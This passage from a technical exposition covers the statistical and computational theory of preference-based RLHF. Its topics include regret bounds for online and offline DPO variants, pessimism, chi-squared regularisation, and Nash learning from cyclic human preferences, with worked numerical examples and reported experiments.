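Logarithmic regret is consistent with the lower bound for passive exploration, under which online DPO can need on the order of min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} comparisons. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(R_max/β) is e^η, and the bounds for greedy sampling contain at least that factor. Regret grows logarithmically in T when β is fixed, while the lower bound shows how the number of comparisons needed can grow as β shrinks.

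Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor in the regret bound for greedy sampling is necessary. The hidden-response problem of Foster and colleagues shows that some exponential factor is necessary. With β = 0.05, the reference policy gives the good response B about once in 22,000 draws, and the fitted policy can remain equal to the reference policy until B appears. At two draws per round, B takes about 11,000 rounds to appear on average. Each of these rounds has a shortfall of 0.5, so the expected regret reaches about 5,500, or e^(η/2)/4, before the first useful comparison.

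Making B rarer lowers the shortfall but lengthens the wait. If the reference policy gives B with probability e^(1−η), the same calculation gives regret of order βe^η. The upper bound for Bradley–Terry comparisons contains ηe^(2η), and the remaining question is whether the exponent can fall from 2η to about η. Wang and colleagues do not lower the exponent for the Bradley–Terry model. Their improvement is for preferences that need not come from a reward, where the target is an equilibrium policy. There, they lower the factor in the bound that depends on the eluder dimension from order η³e^(9η) to ηe^η.

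The exponential factor comes from greedy sampling, since optimistic algorithms avoid it. For K arms with numerical rewards, Ji and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm has regret of order ηK log² T, and that every algorithm has regret of at least order ηK log T on some problem. When η exceeds about √(T/K), the penalty is too weak to matter and the regret returns to the usual order √(KT). With 10 arms and a million rounds, this happens when β is below about 0.003.

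These bounds are in terms of rounds, not computation. In the hidden-response problem, an optimistic learner that knew B was possible could give it almost all the probability after one round. Optimism can therefore avoid nearly all the labels that greedy sampling would use to compare the ordinary response A with itself. But a learner that can only sample from a language model still has to search for B.

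### The computation that remains

Greedy sampling avoids the convex maximisation required by UCB methods and the posterior sampling required by Thompson methods. It still requires fitting the reward and sampling from the resulting policy.

The theorems assume that the fitted reward function attains the global maximum of the likelihood over the whole class of reward functions. For linear rewards, finding this maximum is logistic regression, without the bonus that makes XPO's loss hard to minimise. When every layer of a neural network is trained, gradient descent may stop at a worse fit, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

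Zhao and colleagues assume an oracle for sampling from the fitted policy and suggest rejection sampling as a practical approximation. Exact rejection sampling avoids computing Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response, and the bounded ratio also limits how many draws it needs. If the learner accepts each draw from the reference policy with probability exp(η(R̂(x, y) − 1)), it needs e^η/Z(x) draws on average. That is at most about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 0.1, however many responses exist.

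With linear rewards and a strong penalty, greedy sampling is efficient in both labels and computation, but the bounds on both grow exponentially in 1/β. This agrees with the hardness theorem of Foster and colleagues for proper algorithms, which submit only fresh draws from the policies they train. Greedy sampling is proper, and it can run in time polynomial in e^(1/β) because it does not keep the number of labels polynomial in 1/β.

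### Simulations with three to six responses

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with six possible responses and a reward xᵀWy, where the prompt x and the response y are vectors of five numbers and W is a 5 × 5 matrix. With β = 1, greedy sampling performed about as well as two optimistic versions, although its total regret was slightly higher by the end. Greedy sampling also converged for η = 2 and η = 3. Each result is an average over five runs.

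The simulated rewards don't seem to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The simulation draws every entry of x, W and y uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average reward is about 3, unless the description omits a rescaling step.

Kang reused this problem with 50 runs of 200 rounds, after searching for an instance in which the best response always leads by at least 0.2. The fitted model ranked the right response first in almost all cases well before round 100. The reference policy gives each of the six responses with probability one-sixth, so no policy can raise a response's probability by more than a factor of six, whatever β is. The experiment therefore cannot show the exponential effect of poor coverage.

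Wang and colleagues varied the penalty much more widely, from η = 0.5 to η = 2,000, in a problem with numerical rewards, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds and 10 random seeds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic algorithm for small and moderate η. It had higher regret for large η, because the greedy policy put nearly all its probability on whichever response looked best and could keep choosing the wrong one. None of these simulations involved a language model or a human annotator.

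## Is learning from a fixed set of comparisons computationally easier?

Developers often train on comparisons that someone else collected earlier. In this offline setting, the learner receives T answered comparisons and must output a policy without requesting more. It no longer has to choose what people compare, the step that makes optimism intractable. But it can't correct a mistake by trying a response and asking people about it.

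### Why trusting the fitted reward fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with one prompt and four responses. Two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
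| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison is between responses 2 and 3, which differ only in the first. Response 2 is worse than response 3 but wins this comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight of the first feature is positive, and a learner that picks the response with the highest fitted reward chooses response 1 or 2 instead of response 4, losing at least 1 unit of reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss of reward never falls below 0.1, however large the dataset, because more comparisons between responses 1 and 2 improve only the estimate of the second weight.

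### Subtracting the error bar

Pessimism chooses the policy with the highest value under the least favourable reward in the confidence set. For linear rewards, this means choosing

π̂ = argmax_π { ⟨θ̂_T, φ(π) − v⟩ − b_T ‖φ(π) − v‖_{V_T⁻¹} }.

This is the optimistic rule with a minus sign and with a fixed reference vector v in place of φ(π′_t). Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

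In the example, if response 3 is the reference, T = 10,000, λ = 1 and b_T = 5, suppose response 2 won its comparison with response 3 and the fitted weights are 1.4 and 0.1. Response 1 then has an estimated advantage of 1.5 and an error bar of 3.5, so its pessimistic value is −2.0. Response 4 has an estimated advantage of 0.1 and an error bar of 0.05, so its pessimistic value is 0.05, and the learner correctly chooses it. In simulations of this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, the shortfall shrank towards zero with pessimism but not without it.

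The guarantee follows in a few steps. If θ* is in the confidence set, a policy's pessimistic value is at most its true value and at least its true value minus two error bars. The chosen policy has a pessimistic value at least as high as that of the best policy π*, so

V* − V(π̂) ≤ 2 b_T ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{V_T⁻¹}.

In the proof for optimism, the shortfall was at most twice the bonus of the policy the learner chose, and running that policy shrank its bonus. Here the bound contains the error bar of the best policy, which depends on what the dataset happens to cover. If the data cover the relevant directions in fixed proportions, the weighted length is Λ/√T for some constant Λ, and the shortfall is of order κΛ√(d/T). Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order Λ√(d/T) for every offline method. The narrower confidence set of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduces κ to √κ in the upper bound.

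If no comparison tests a direction in which π* differs from v, the bound never shrinks. But the same inequality holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

### What the change of sign does

A policy that tosses a coin at the start and then follows either π or π′ has feature expectations halfway between theirs, so the set of feature expectations is convex. Optimism is hard because it maximises a convex function over this set. Pessimism maximises a linear function minus a norm, which is concave, so any local maximum over the set is also global.

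In the chain of H binary choices, optimism requires finding the longest vector among 2^H sign patterns, which can amount to solving a maximum cut problem. When the estimated reward and v are both zero, pessimism requires finding the shortest vector in the whole cube. That vector is zero, and tossing a fair coin at every step achieves it.

This ease depends on allowing random policies. If past comparisons tested every direction well except one, a learner restricted to deterministic policies would have to choose signs that make a weighted sum close to zero. A special case of this is the partition problem, dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard.

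With random policies and known transitions, a learner can solve the pessimistic problem using the ordinary reinforcement-learning oracle. It repeats two steps:

1. Find the best policy π_k for the current reward θ.
2. Move θ a short way against φ(π_k) − v, so that π_k looks worse, and return to the nearest point of the confidence set if θ has left it.

The learner then picks one of the K policies at random. With suitable step sizes, the resulting mixture is within order 1/√K of the pessimistic optimum, and in a small MDP the procedure takes polynomial time. Reversing the sign does not create an efficient oracle where none exists, as when the best response must be found among 10^500 texts.

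### General reward functions

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to rewards that need not be linear. Their confidence set contains every reward function whose likelihood is close to the best fit's. The algorithm then solves

max over π of min over r of { J(π, r) − E[r(τ)], with τ drawn from a reference distribution },

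where J(π, r) is the expected reward of π under r. They describe this step as "computationally hard in general", in a remark rather than a theorem.

The sign still helps with part of the problem. For each fixed reward, the objective is linear in the policy's distribution over trajectories, so its minimum over rewards is concave in that distribution. Finding the least favourable reward is the difficult part, because the neural networks that fit a dataset don't form a convex set.

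For practical use, Zhan and colleagues replace the confidence set with a penalty for fitting the answers badly, and train two networks against each other. The policy takes gradient steps towards higher reward. The reward model takes steps that lower the scores of the policy's trajectories and raise those of reference trajectories, while still fitting the comparisons. Zhan and colleagues expect this to work because a similar method did well on standard offline benchmarks, but such training is not guaranteed to converge. For example, if one player changes x to increase xy while the other changes y to decrease it, simultaneous gradient steps of fixed size spiral away from the solution at x = y = 0.

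For an exact solution, the shortfall against any target policy is at most of order

κ √(C_tr · log N / T),

where N measures the size of the reward class and C_tr is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and under the data. The bound uses one of the two data distributions as the reference. The coefficient can be much smaller when rewards have structure, as linear ones do. It is zero when the target is the reference distribution itself, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that generated the reference trajectories.

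Covering whole trajectories can be much harder than covering single steps, as in the earlier example with 20 binary choices. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately isn't enough, even when the reward is a sum over steps. For example, suppose an episode has two steps, each with a choice of left or right, and the data contain only left–right and right–left. Each choice appears half the time at each step. But if the two trajectories have equal rewards, no number of comparisons between them can show whether left–left is the best trajectory or the worst.

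Comparing single actions avoids the maximum over minimums. If people judge two actions by how well things would go under the best continuation, a learner can fit scores to those judgements and choose the highest-scoring action in each state. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for this greedy rule without pessimism, assuming the best action is rarely only slightly better than another. The data must cover the states the best policy visits, and the comparisons there must include the alternative actions. The method also relies on people being able to judge the best continuation, which may be what the learner is supposed to discover.

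### Pessimism as a supervised loss

With a KL penalty, pessimism can become a single training loss. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind SEA) starts from a maximum over policies of a minimum over rewards and exchanges the order of the two. The inner maximum is then the best achievable value J*(r), which DPO's formula expresses through the policy. The resulting loss is

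L(π) = −Σ_s log σ(m_s) − α Σ_s log π(ỹ_s|x_s),

where m_s is the DPO margin and ỹ_s is a response from a baseline distribution. The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating those responses. It has the same form as XPO's exploration bonus, with the opposite sign. In practice, the baseline responses are the ones people preferred.

The supervised term corrects a weakness of DPO. The DPO margin stays the same if the winner's and loser's probabilities fall by the same factor, so the policy can move probability to responses nobody has compared. The supervised term penalizes this shift by training the policy to imitate baseline responses.

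The change of sign also makes the loss easier to minimise. For linear softmax policies, the supervised term is convex, like the DPO loss, so their sum has none of the spurious local minima of XPO's loss. In the earlier example, β = 0.05 and the reference policy gives response B once in a million draws. Suppose B wins its only comparison with the ordinary response A by luck, and the implied reward difference is capped at 1. DPO alone then raises B's probability to 99.8%, but adding a supervised term on A with total weight 1 lowers it to 1.9%.

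Liu, Lu and colleagues prove a shortfall of order 1/√T when the data cover the target policy. Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires conditions on the reward class, including a form of convexity. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum. Gradient descent can find it for linear softmax policies, but this has not been proved for a full neural network.

### Replacing the logarithm

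*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to protect an offline learner. Reward errors can grow with the ratio π/π_ref, but the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. If a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million draws, the KL divergence is only 6.2, while the average ratio under the policy is about 250,000.

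χ²-regularised preference optimisation adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over reference responses. Solving for the reward as in DPO replaces log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), with z + log z. The margin becomes

m = β[z⁺ + log z⁺] − β[z⁻ + log z⁻],

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the ratios for the winner and the loser. The learner minimises the logistic loss of this margin, after capping the margin at a limit set by the range of the rewards. In the example where B wins by luck, an implied reward advantage of 1 now raises B's probability by a factor of about 18, to 0.0018%. B stays this rare even if it really is the better response, unless the developer lowers β.

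For comparisons drawn from the reference policy and a suitable β, the shortfall in expected reward against any target policy π is at most of order

√(C_π · log|Π| / T),

times a factor that is exponential in the reward range. C_π is the average of π/π_ref over the target policy's own responses, so it never exceeds the largest ratio. The theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains the optimum of the new objective and that the learner minimises the loss exactly. Each gradient step requires about as much computation as in DPO. But the margin is no longer linear in θ for linear softmax policies, so the loss generally isn't convex.

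When the KL penalty is strong, an offline learner may not need pessimism at all. Wu and colleagues prove that fitting the reward and using the corresponding KL-regularised policy is enough with

6η e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. If the pairs come from that policy, C is about 1. With N = 2^100, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 87,000 comparisons for β = 1 and 57 trillion for β = 0.1. The growth in 1/ε matches what earlier work achieved with pessimism, but without a search over a confidence set.

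### Who does the exploring

A good dataset can remove a computational problem as well as a statistical one. In the earlier game with a row of buttons, the player had to solve a logic puzzle to find the winning button. If the dataset includes a press of that button, the learner can find the answer in the data, because whoever collected the data has already solved the puzzle or been lucky.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore say that offline learning only moves the problem of exploration to the data-collection phase. Wang and colleagues warn that, without a good existing dataset, collecting enough samples to learn the full reward first is at least as hard as reinforcement learning. Pessimism stops the learner from choosing a bad response that looks good by chance, but the learner still can't identify a good response that is missing from the data unless the features connect it to responses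 that are there. Responses written by people or by a stronger model can fill these gaps, but the developer has to obtain them before training.

Recent evidence also favours collecting comparisons during training. In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, online training beat offline training with the same number of labels, even when the online pairs were chosen at random. But the experiment did not include the pessimistic losses described here, so it doesn't show how much those losses could narrow the gap.

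## What changes when preferences do not follow from a single reward?

Suppose three people rank three responses to the same prompt. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No single reward can match these majority preferences, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

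A learner can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such data, but the result depends on which pairs people compared. If they compared all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If they compared only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward falls by ln 2 from A to B and again from B to C. The model then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although A would win only a third of those comparisons. Collecting more comparisons of the same two pairs does not correct this error.

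Many dueling bandit algorithms assume a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that problems without one are common in practice. Wang and colleagues, who built the P2R interface, note that in experiments even one person's preferences can be inconsistent in this way.

### A mixture that no policy beats

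In a cycle, every response loses to some other response, but a random mixture of responses can avoid losing on average. A von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. In the example, it gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Against A, these responses win 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 of the time, which averages to one half.

The probabilities are unequal when the winning margins differ. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. In a cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins over 50% are 10 points for B against C, 20 for C against A and 40 for A against B, so the von Neumann winner gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

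Dudík and colleagues treat the comparison as a game between two players, each of whom picks a response and wants it to win. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this game has an optimal random strategy, so a von Neumann winner always exists. Given a table of all the win probabilities, linear programming finds one in time polynomial in the number of responses. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner.

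Another option is the Borda winner, the response with the highest average win rate against the others. In the unequal cycle, A is the Borda winner, with an average of 60% to C's 55%. But if the list contains two copies of A, C's average rises to 60% and A's falls to 57%, so C becomes the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner splits A's probability between the copies. Handling duplicates correctly matters for large policy classes, which may contain many identical policies.

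The von Neumann winner does not protect minorities. If 60% of people prefer A to every alternative and 40% dislike it, the von Neumann winner always gives A.

A policy's duality gap measures how far it is from a von Neumann winner. The gap is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against the policy, minus the lowest win rate the policy achieves against any opponent. In the unequal cycle, a policy that always gives C loses to B 60% of the time, so its gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A policy that always gives B has a gap of 0.8.

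### Lower regret or less computation

Dudík and colleagues offer a choice between low regret and manageable computation. In their problem, the learner sees a context, such as a user's search query, and picks two of K actions to compare. A policy maps contexts to actions, and the learner competes with the best of N policies.

The algorithm SparringEXP4.P runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks an action, and a person compares the two actions. The winning copy receives a reward of 1 and the other receives −1. The regret bound holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. However, each copy keeps a weight for every policy, so time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies.

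Two other algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, avoid these weights. They first compare pairs of actions chosen uniformly at random and record the results. They then look for a mixture of policies that no policy beats on the recorded data, again by playing two strategies against each other. Each update needs the policy with the lowest total cost on the recorded contexts, and an oracle for classification problems supplies it. With L = ln(N/δ), and ignoring constants, the guarantees are:

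| Algorithm | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| SparringEXP4.P | √(KTL) | Time and memory proportional to N |
| SparringFPL | (K²T²L)^(1/3) | K^(10/3) T^(4/3) / L^(1/3) oracle calls |
| ProjectedGD | (K²T²L)^(1/3) | K^(16/3) T^(4/3) / L^(4/3) oracle calls |

With 10 actions, a million rounds, 2^100 policies and δ = 0.05, SparringEXP4.P has regret of about 27,000 but needs about 10^30 weights. The other two algorithms each have regret of about 193,000 and make 52 billion and 72 billion oracle calls respectively, but the number of calls does not grow with N, the number of policies. Dudík and colleagues concede that the oracle idealises ordinary classification algorithms.

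The higher regret comes from exploring uniformly before using the data. Reaching an average shortfall of ε therefore takes about 1/ε³ rounds instead of 1/ε². Uniform exploration is also infeasible when each of 10^500 possible responses is an action.

### Self-play for language models

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same game to language models. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines its basic quantity as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to another. Adding a KL penalty for both players gives the objective

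J_β(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

One player chooses π to maximise it and the other chooses π′ to minimise it. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone, and both players use the same policy π* there. It satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π*)/β).

This is the earlier formula for the best policy, with the reward replaced by the win rate against π* itself. Because π* appears on both sides, a learner has to approach it in steps. Mirror descent, the standard procedure, repeats the update

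π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−ρβ) · π_ref(y|x)^(ρβ) · exp(ρ · P(y beats π_t)),

where ρ is the step size. Responses that beat the current policy become more likely, while the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

Without the penalty, the policy can chase its own tail. Suppose that in the cycle with equal margins it gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. C has the highest win rate, 54%, so its probability rises. Once C is common, B wins more often, and then A. In this game every step takes the policy slightly further from the equilibrium. However, the average of all the policies does converge. With K responses, equal starting probabilities and a suitable step size, no opponent beats the average of t policies with probability above

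½ + √(ln K/(2t)).

For three responses and 10,000 steps, that is 50.7%. But using an average of 10,000 language models means storing them all or training another model to imitate them, so engineers would rather have a guarantee for the last policy.

The KL penalty provides one. If the learner knows the exact win probabilities and starts from the reference policy, a standard argument gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ρβ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ρ²/2.

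The penalty multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 1 − ρβ, and the last term bounds the overshoot. With ρ = 2/(β(t + 2)), the distance is at most 2/(β²(t + 1)) after t steps. For β = 0.1, about 20,000 steps bring it below 0.01.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the last policy can converge without the penalty. Their method, optimistic multiplicative weights, counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones. "Optimistic" here means anticipating the opponent's next move, not favouring uncertain rewards. After an initial phase, the duality gap shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on the game. The proof needs an equilibrium that gives every response nonzero probability. This condition would fail for the full set of possible texts, because a language model can produce gibberish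 that loses to every sensible response.

These results treat the preferences as known. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) instead studies players who see only the outcomes of their own moves. The error of the last strategy shrinks like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

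Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that most analyses of Nash learning also assume a known game, even though in practice the algorithms learn from comparisons. Munos and colleagues first train a model that predicts preferences, then run mirror descent against a blend of the current and reference policies. Two self-play methods, SPO and SPPO, use win rates among sampled responses. Another, INPO, fits the mirror-descent update directly to pairs of responses with a squared loss. As in DPO, the normalising sum cancels when the loss compares two responses, so each update is ordinary gradient training.

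### Learning the game from comparisons

An online learner must discover the preferences while it searches for the equilibrium, and it must also learn how its policy would fare against opponents it has never sampled. Ye and colleagues (2024) added a second policy to gather this information and achieved regret of order √T. Their algorithm fits a preference model, computes the equilibrium policy under that model, and then chooses the second policy to make the outcome against the first as uncertain as possible. Wu and colleagues found this second policy too computationally demanding for their own simulations, which had only six responses, so they replaced it with the best of a few sampled responses.

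Their greedy sampling uses the reference policy instead and achieves regret of order

e^η · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where N is now the number of candidate preference models. The bound has the same form as for a single reward, but each round now requires the equilibrium of the fitted model, which has no explicit formula.

General preferences also make the constants much worse. For learning from a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues prove that

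8η(e^(2η) + 4η² e^(8η)) · C · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons are enough, where C again measures coverage. With C = 1, N = 2^100, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is 69 million for β = 1, about 800 times the bound for the Bradley–Terry model. For β = 0.1 it exceeds 10^42.

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) assume more structure. In their model, the probability that one response beats another is a fixed curve, such as the logistic, applied to φᵀΘφ′, where φ and φ′ are the responses' features and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed. Two features are enough to produce a cycle. If three responses are equally spaced around a circle and φᵀΘφ′ is 0.8 times the sine of the angle from one to the next, then under the logistic curve each response beats the next two-thirds of the time.

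For this model, greedy sampling has regret of at most order

min{η d⁴ (log T)² / C_min, d² √(T / C_min)},

where C_min measures how well the available responses cover the feature directions. The result holds for any strongly convex penalty, so the fast rate is not peculiar to KL. An algorithm that explores first and then commits has regret of order √(ηrT)/C_min², where 2r bounds the rank of Θ. This grows faster with T but avoids the factor d⁴, which is 10,000 for 10 features. Nan and colleagues point out that, with a KL penalty, the logarithmic bounds of both Wu and Lee still depend exponentially on 1/β.

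They also prove that INPO can fail for the same reason as online DPO. On one problem with β = 0.01, there is at least a 90% probability that it stays a constant distance from the equilibrium for its first 1.8 billion samples. For β = 0.1, the same bound covers less than one sample.

The remedy, ENPO, adds a supervised term to the mirror-descent update to keep the new policy close to the previous one. It also adds an exploring policy, which selects responses on which the data leave the new policy most uncertain. ENPO's regret is of order √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/β, and it needs neither a fitted preference model nor an oracle that solves games. However, the theorem assumes an exact search for the exploring policy, which again requires maximising an uncertainty measure over policies.

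The T in √T is also the number of rounds, not comparisons. In round t, ENPO compares every response collected so far with t fresh ones. This takes about t³ comparisons, which add up to 26 million over 100 rounds. Halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds and therefore about 256 times as many comparisons.

A second algorithm, BENPO, achieves regret of order d_E log(NT/δ)/β. It requires an oracle that finds equilibria, and it searches all possible responses to each prompt for the most uncertain one. Nan and colleagues leave open whether logarithmic regret is possible without solving a game in every round.

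For experiments they used DENPO, which replaces ENPO's search with a cheap approximation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Method and step size | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, default | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| DENPO, default | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| INPO, eight times larger | 30.2 | 17.7 |
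| DENPO, eight times larger | 58.3 | 55.1 |

The starting model scored 34.8 and 36.4, and XPO scored 47.1 and 45.3. DENPO has no advantage over INPO at the default step size, but it does better than INPO as the steps get larger. At eight times the default, INPO falls below the starting model. DENPO adds the supervised term and the exploration together, so greater stability could account for much of its lead. INPO's good results at the default setting also show that real training is far from the worst case, because the KL weight there was 0.0025, for which the lower bound would allow failure for more than 10^40 samples.

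The experiment doesn't test cycles either. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the training preferences by scoring each response separately, and preferences that follow such scores can't form a cycle.

### When people judge whole trajectories

In an MDP, each player in the game runs its own copy of the environment, and people compare the two trajectories. Wang and colleagues show that the problem stays tractable in small MDPs if the judgement depends only on the final states. For example, a person might judge two cleaning robots only by how the kitchens look afterwards.

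Against a fixed opponent, each final state has a definite win rate, which acts as an ordinary reward, so dynamic programming can find the best reply. But the opponent keeps learning, so the reward changes from round to round, and each player needs an algorithm that keeps regret low under changing rewards. Such procedures run in polynomial time both for small tables of states and actions and for linear MDPs. With small tables, the two players find a policy with duality gap ε after about S²AH³/ε² comparisons. For S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 32 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. For linear MDPs the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, or about 10^32 with 10 features and the same H and ε.

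A language model's final state is the complete response, so the result formally covers language models. But S is then at least 10^500 for responses of 100 tokens.

If the judgement can depend on the whole trajectory, dynamic programming over states no longer works, so Wang and colleagues use an optimistic method based on a confidence set. It needs on the order of d_E log N/ε² comparisons to learn the preferences, with a further term for learning the transitions. They prove no bound on its running time. They also note that PbOP, which is computationally inefficient, already finds a von Neumann winner, because its best policy may be random.

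The chain of binary choices shows that the problem itself is computationally hard. Suppose the choice at each step puts one vertex of a graph on one of two sides, and people always prefer the trajectory that cuts more edges. A von Neumann winner must then always produce a maximum cut, since any other trajectory loses to one that does. Finding a von Neumann winner is therefore NP-hard, even for a learner that knows exactly how people judge. These preferences contain no cycle and follow from a single reward, so the hardness comes from judging trajectories as a whole.
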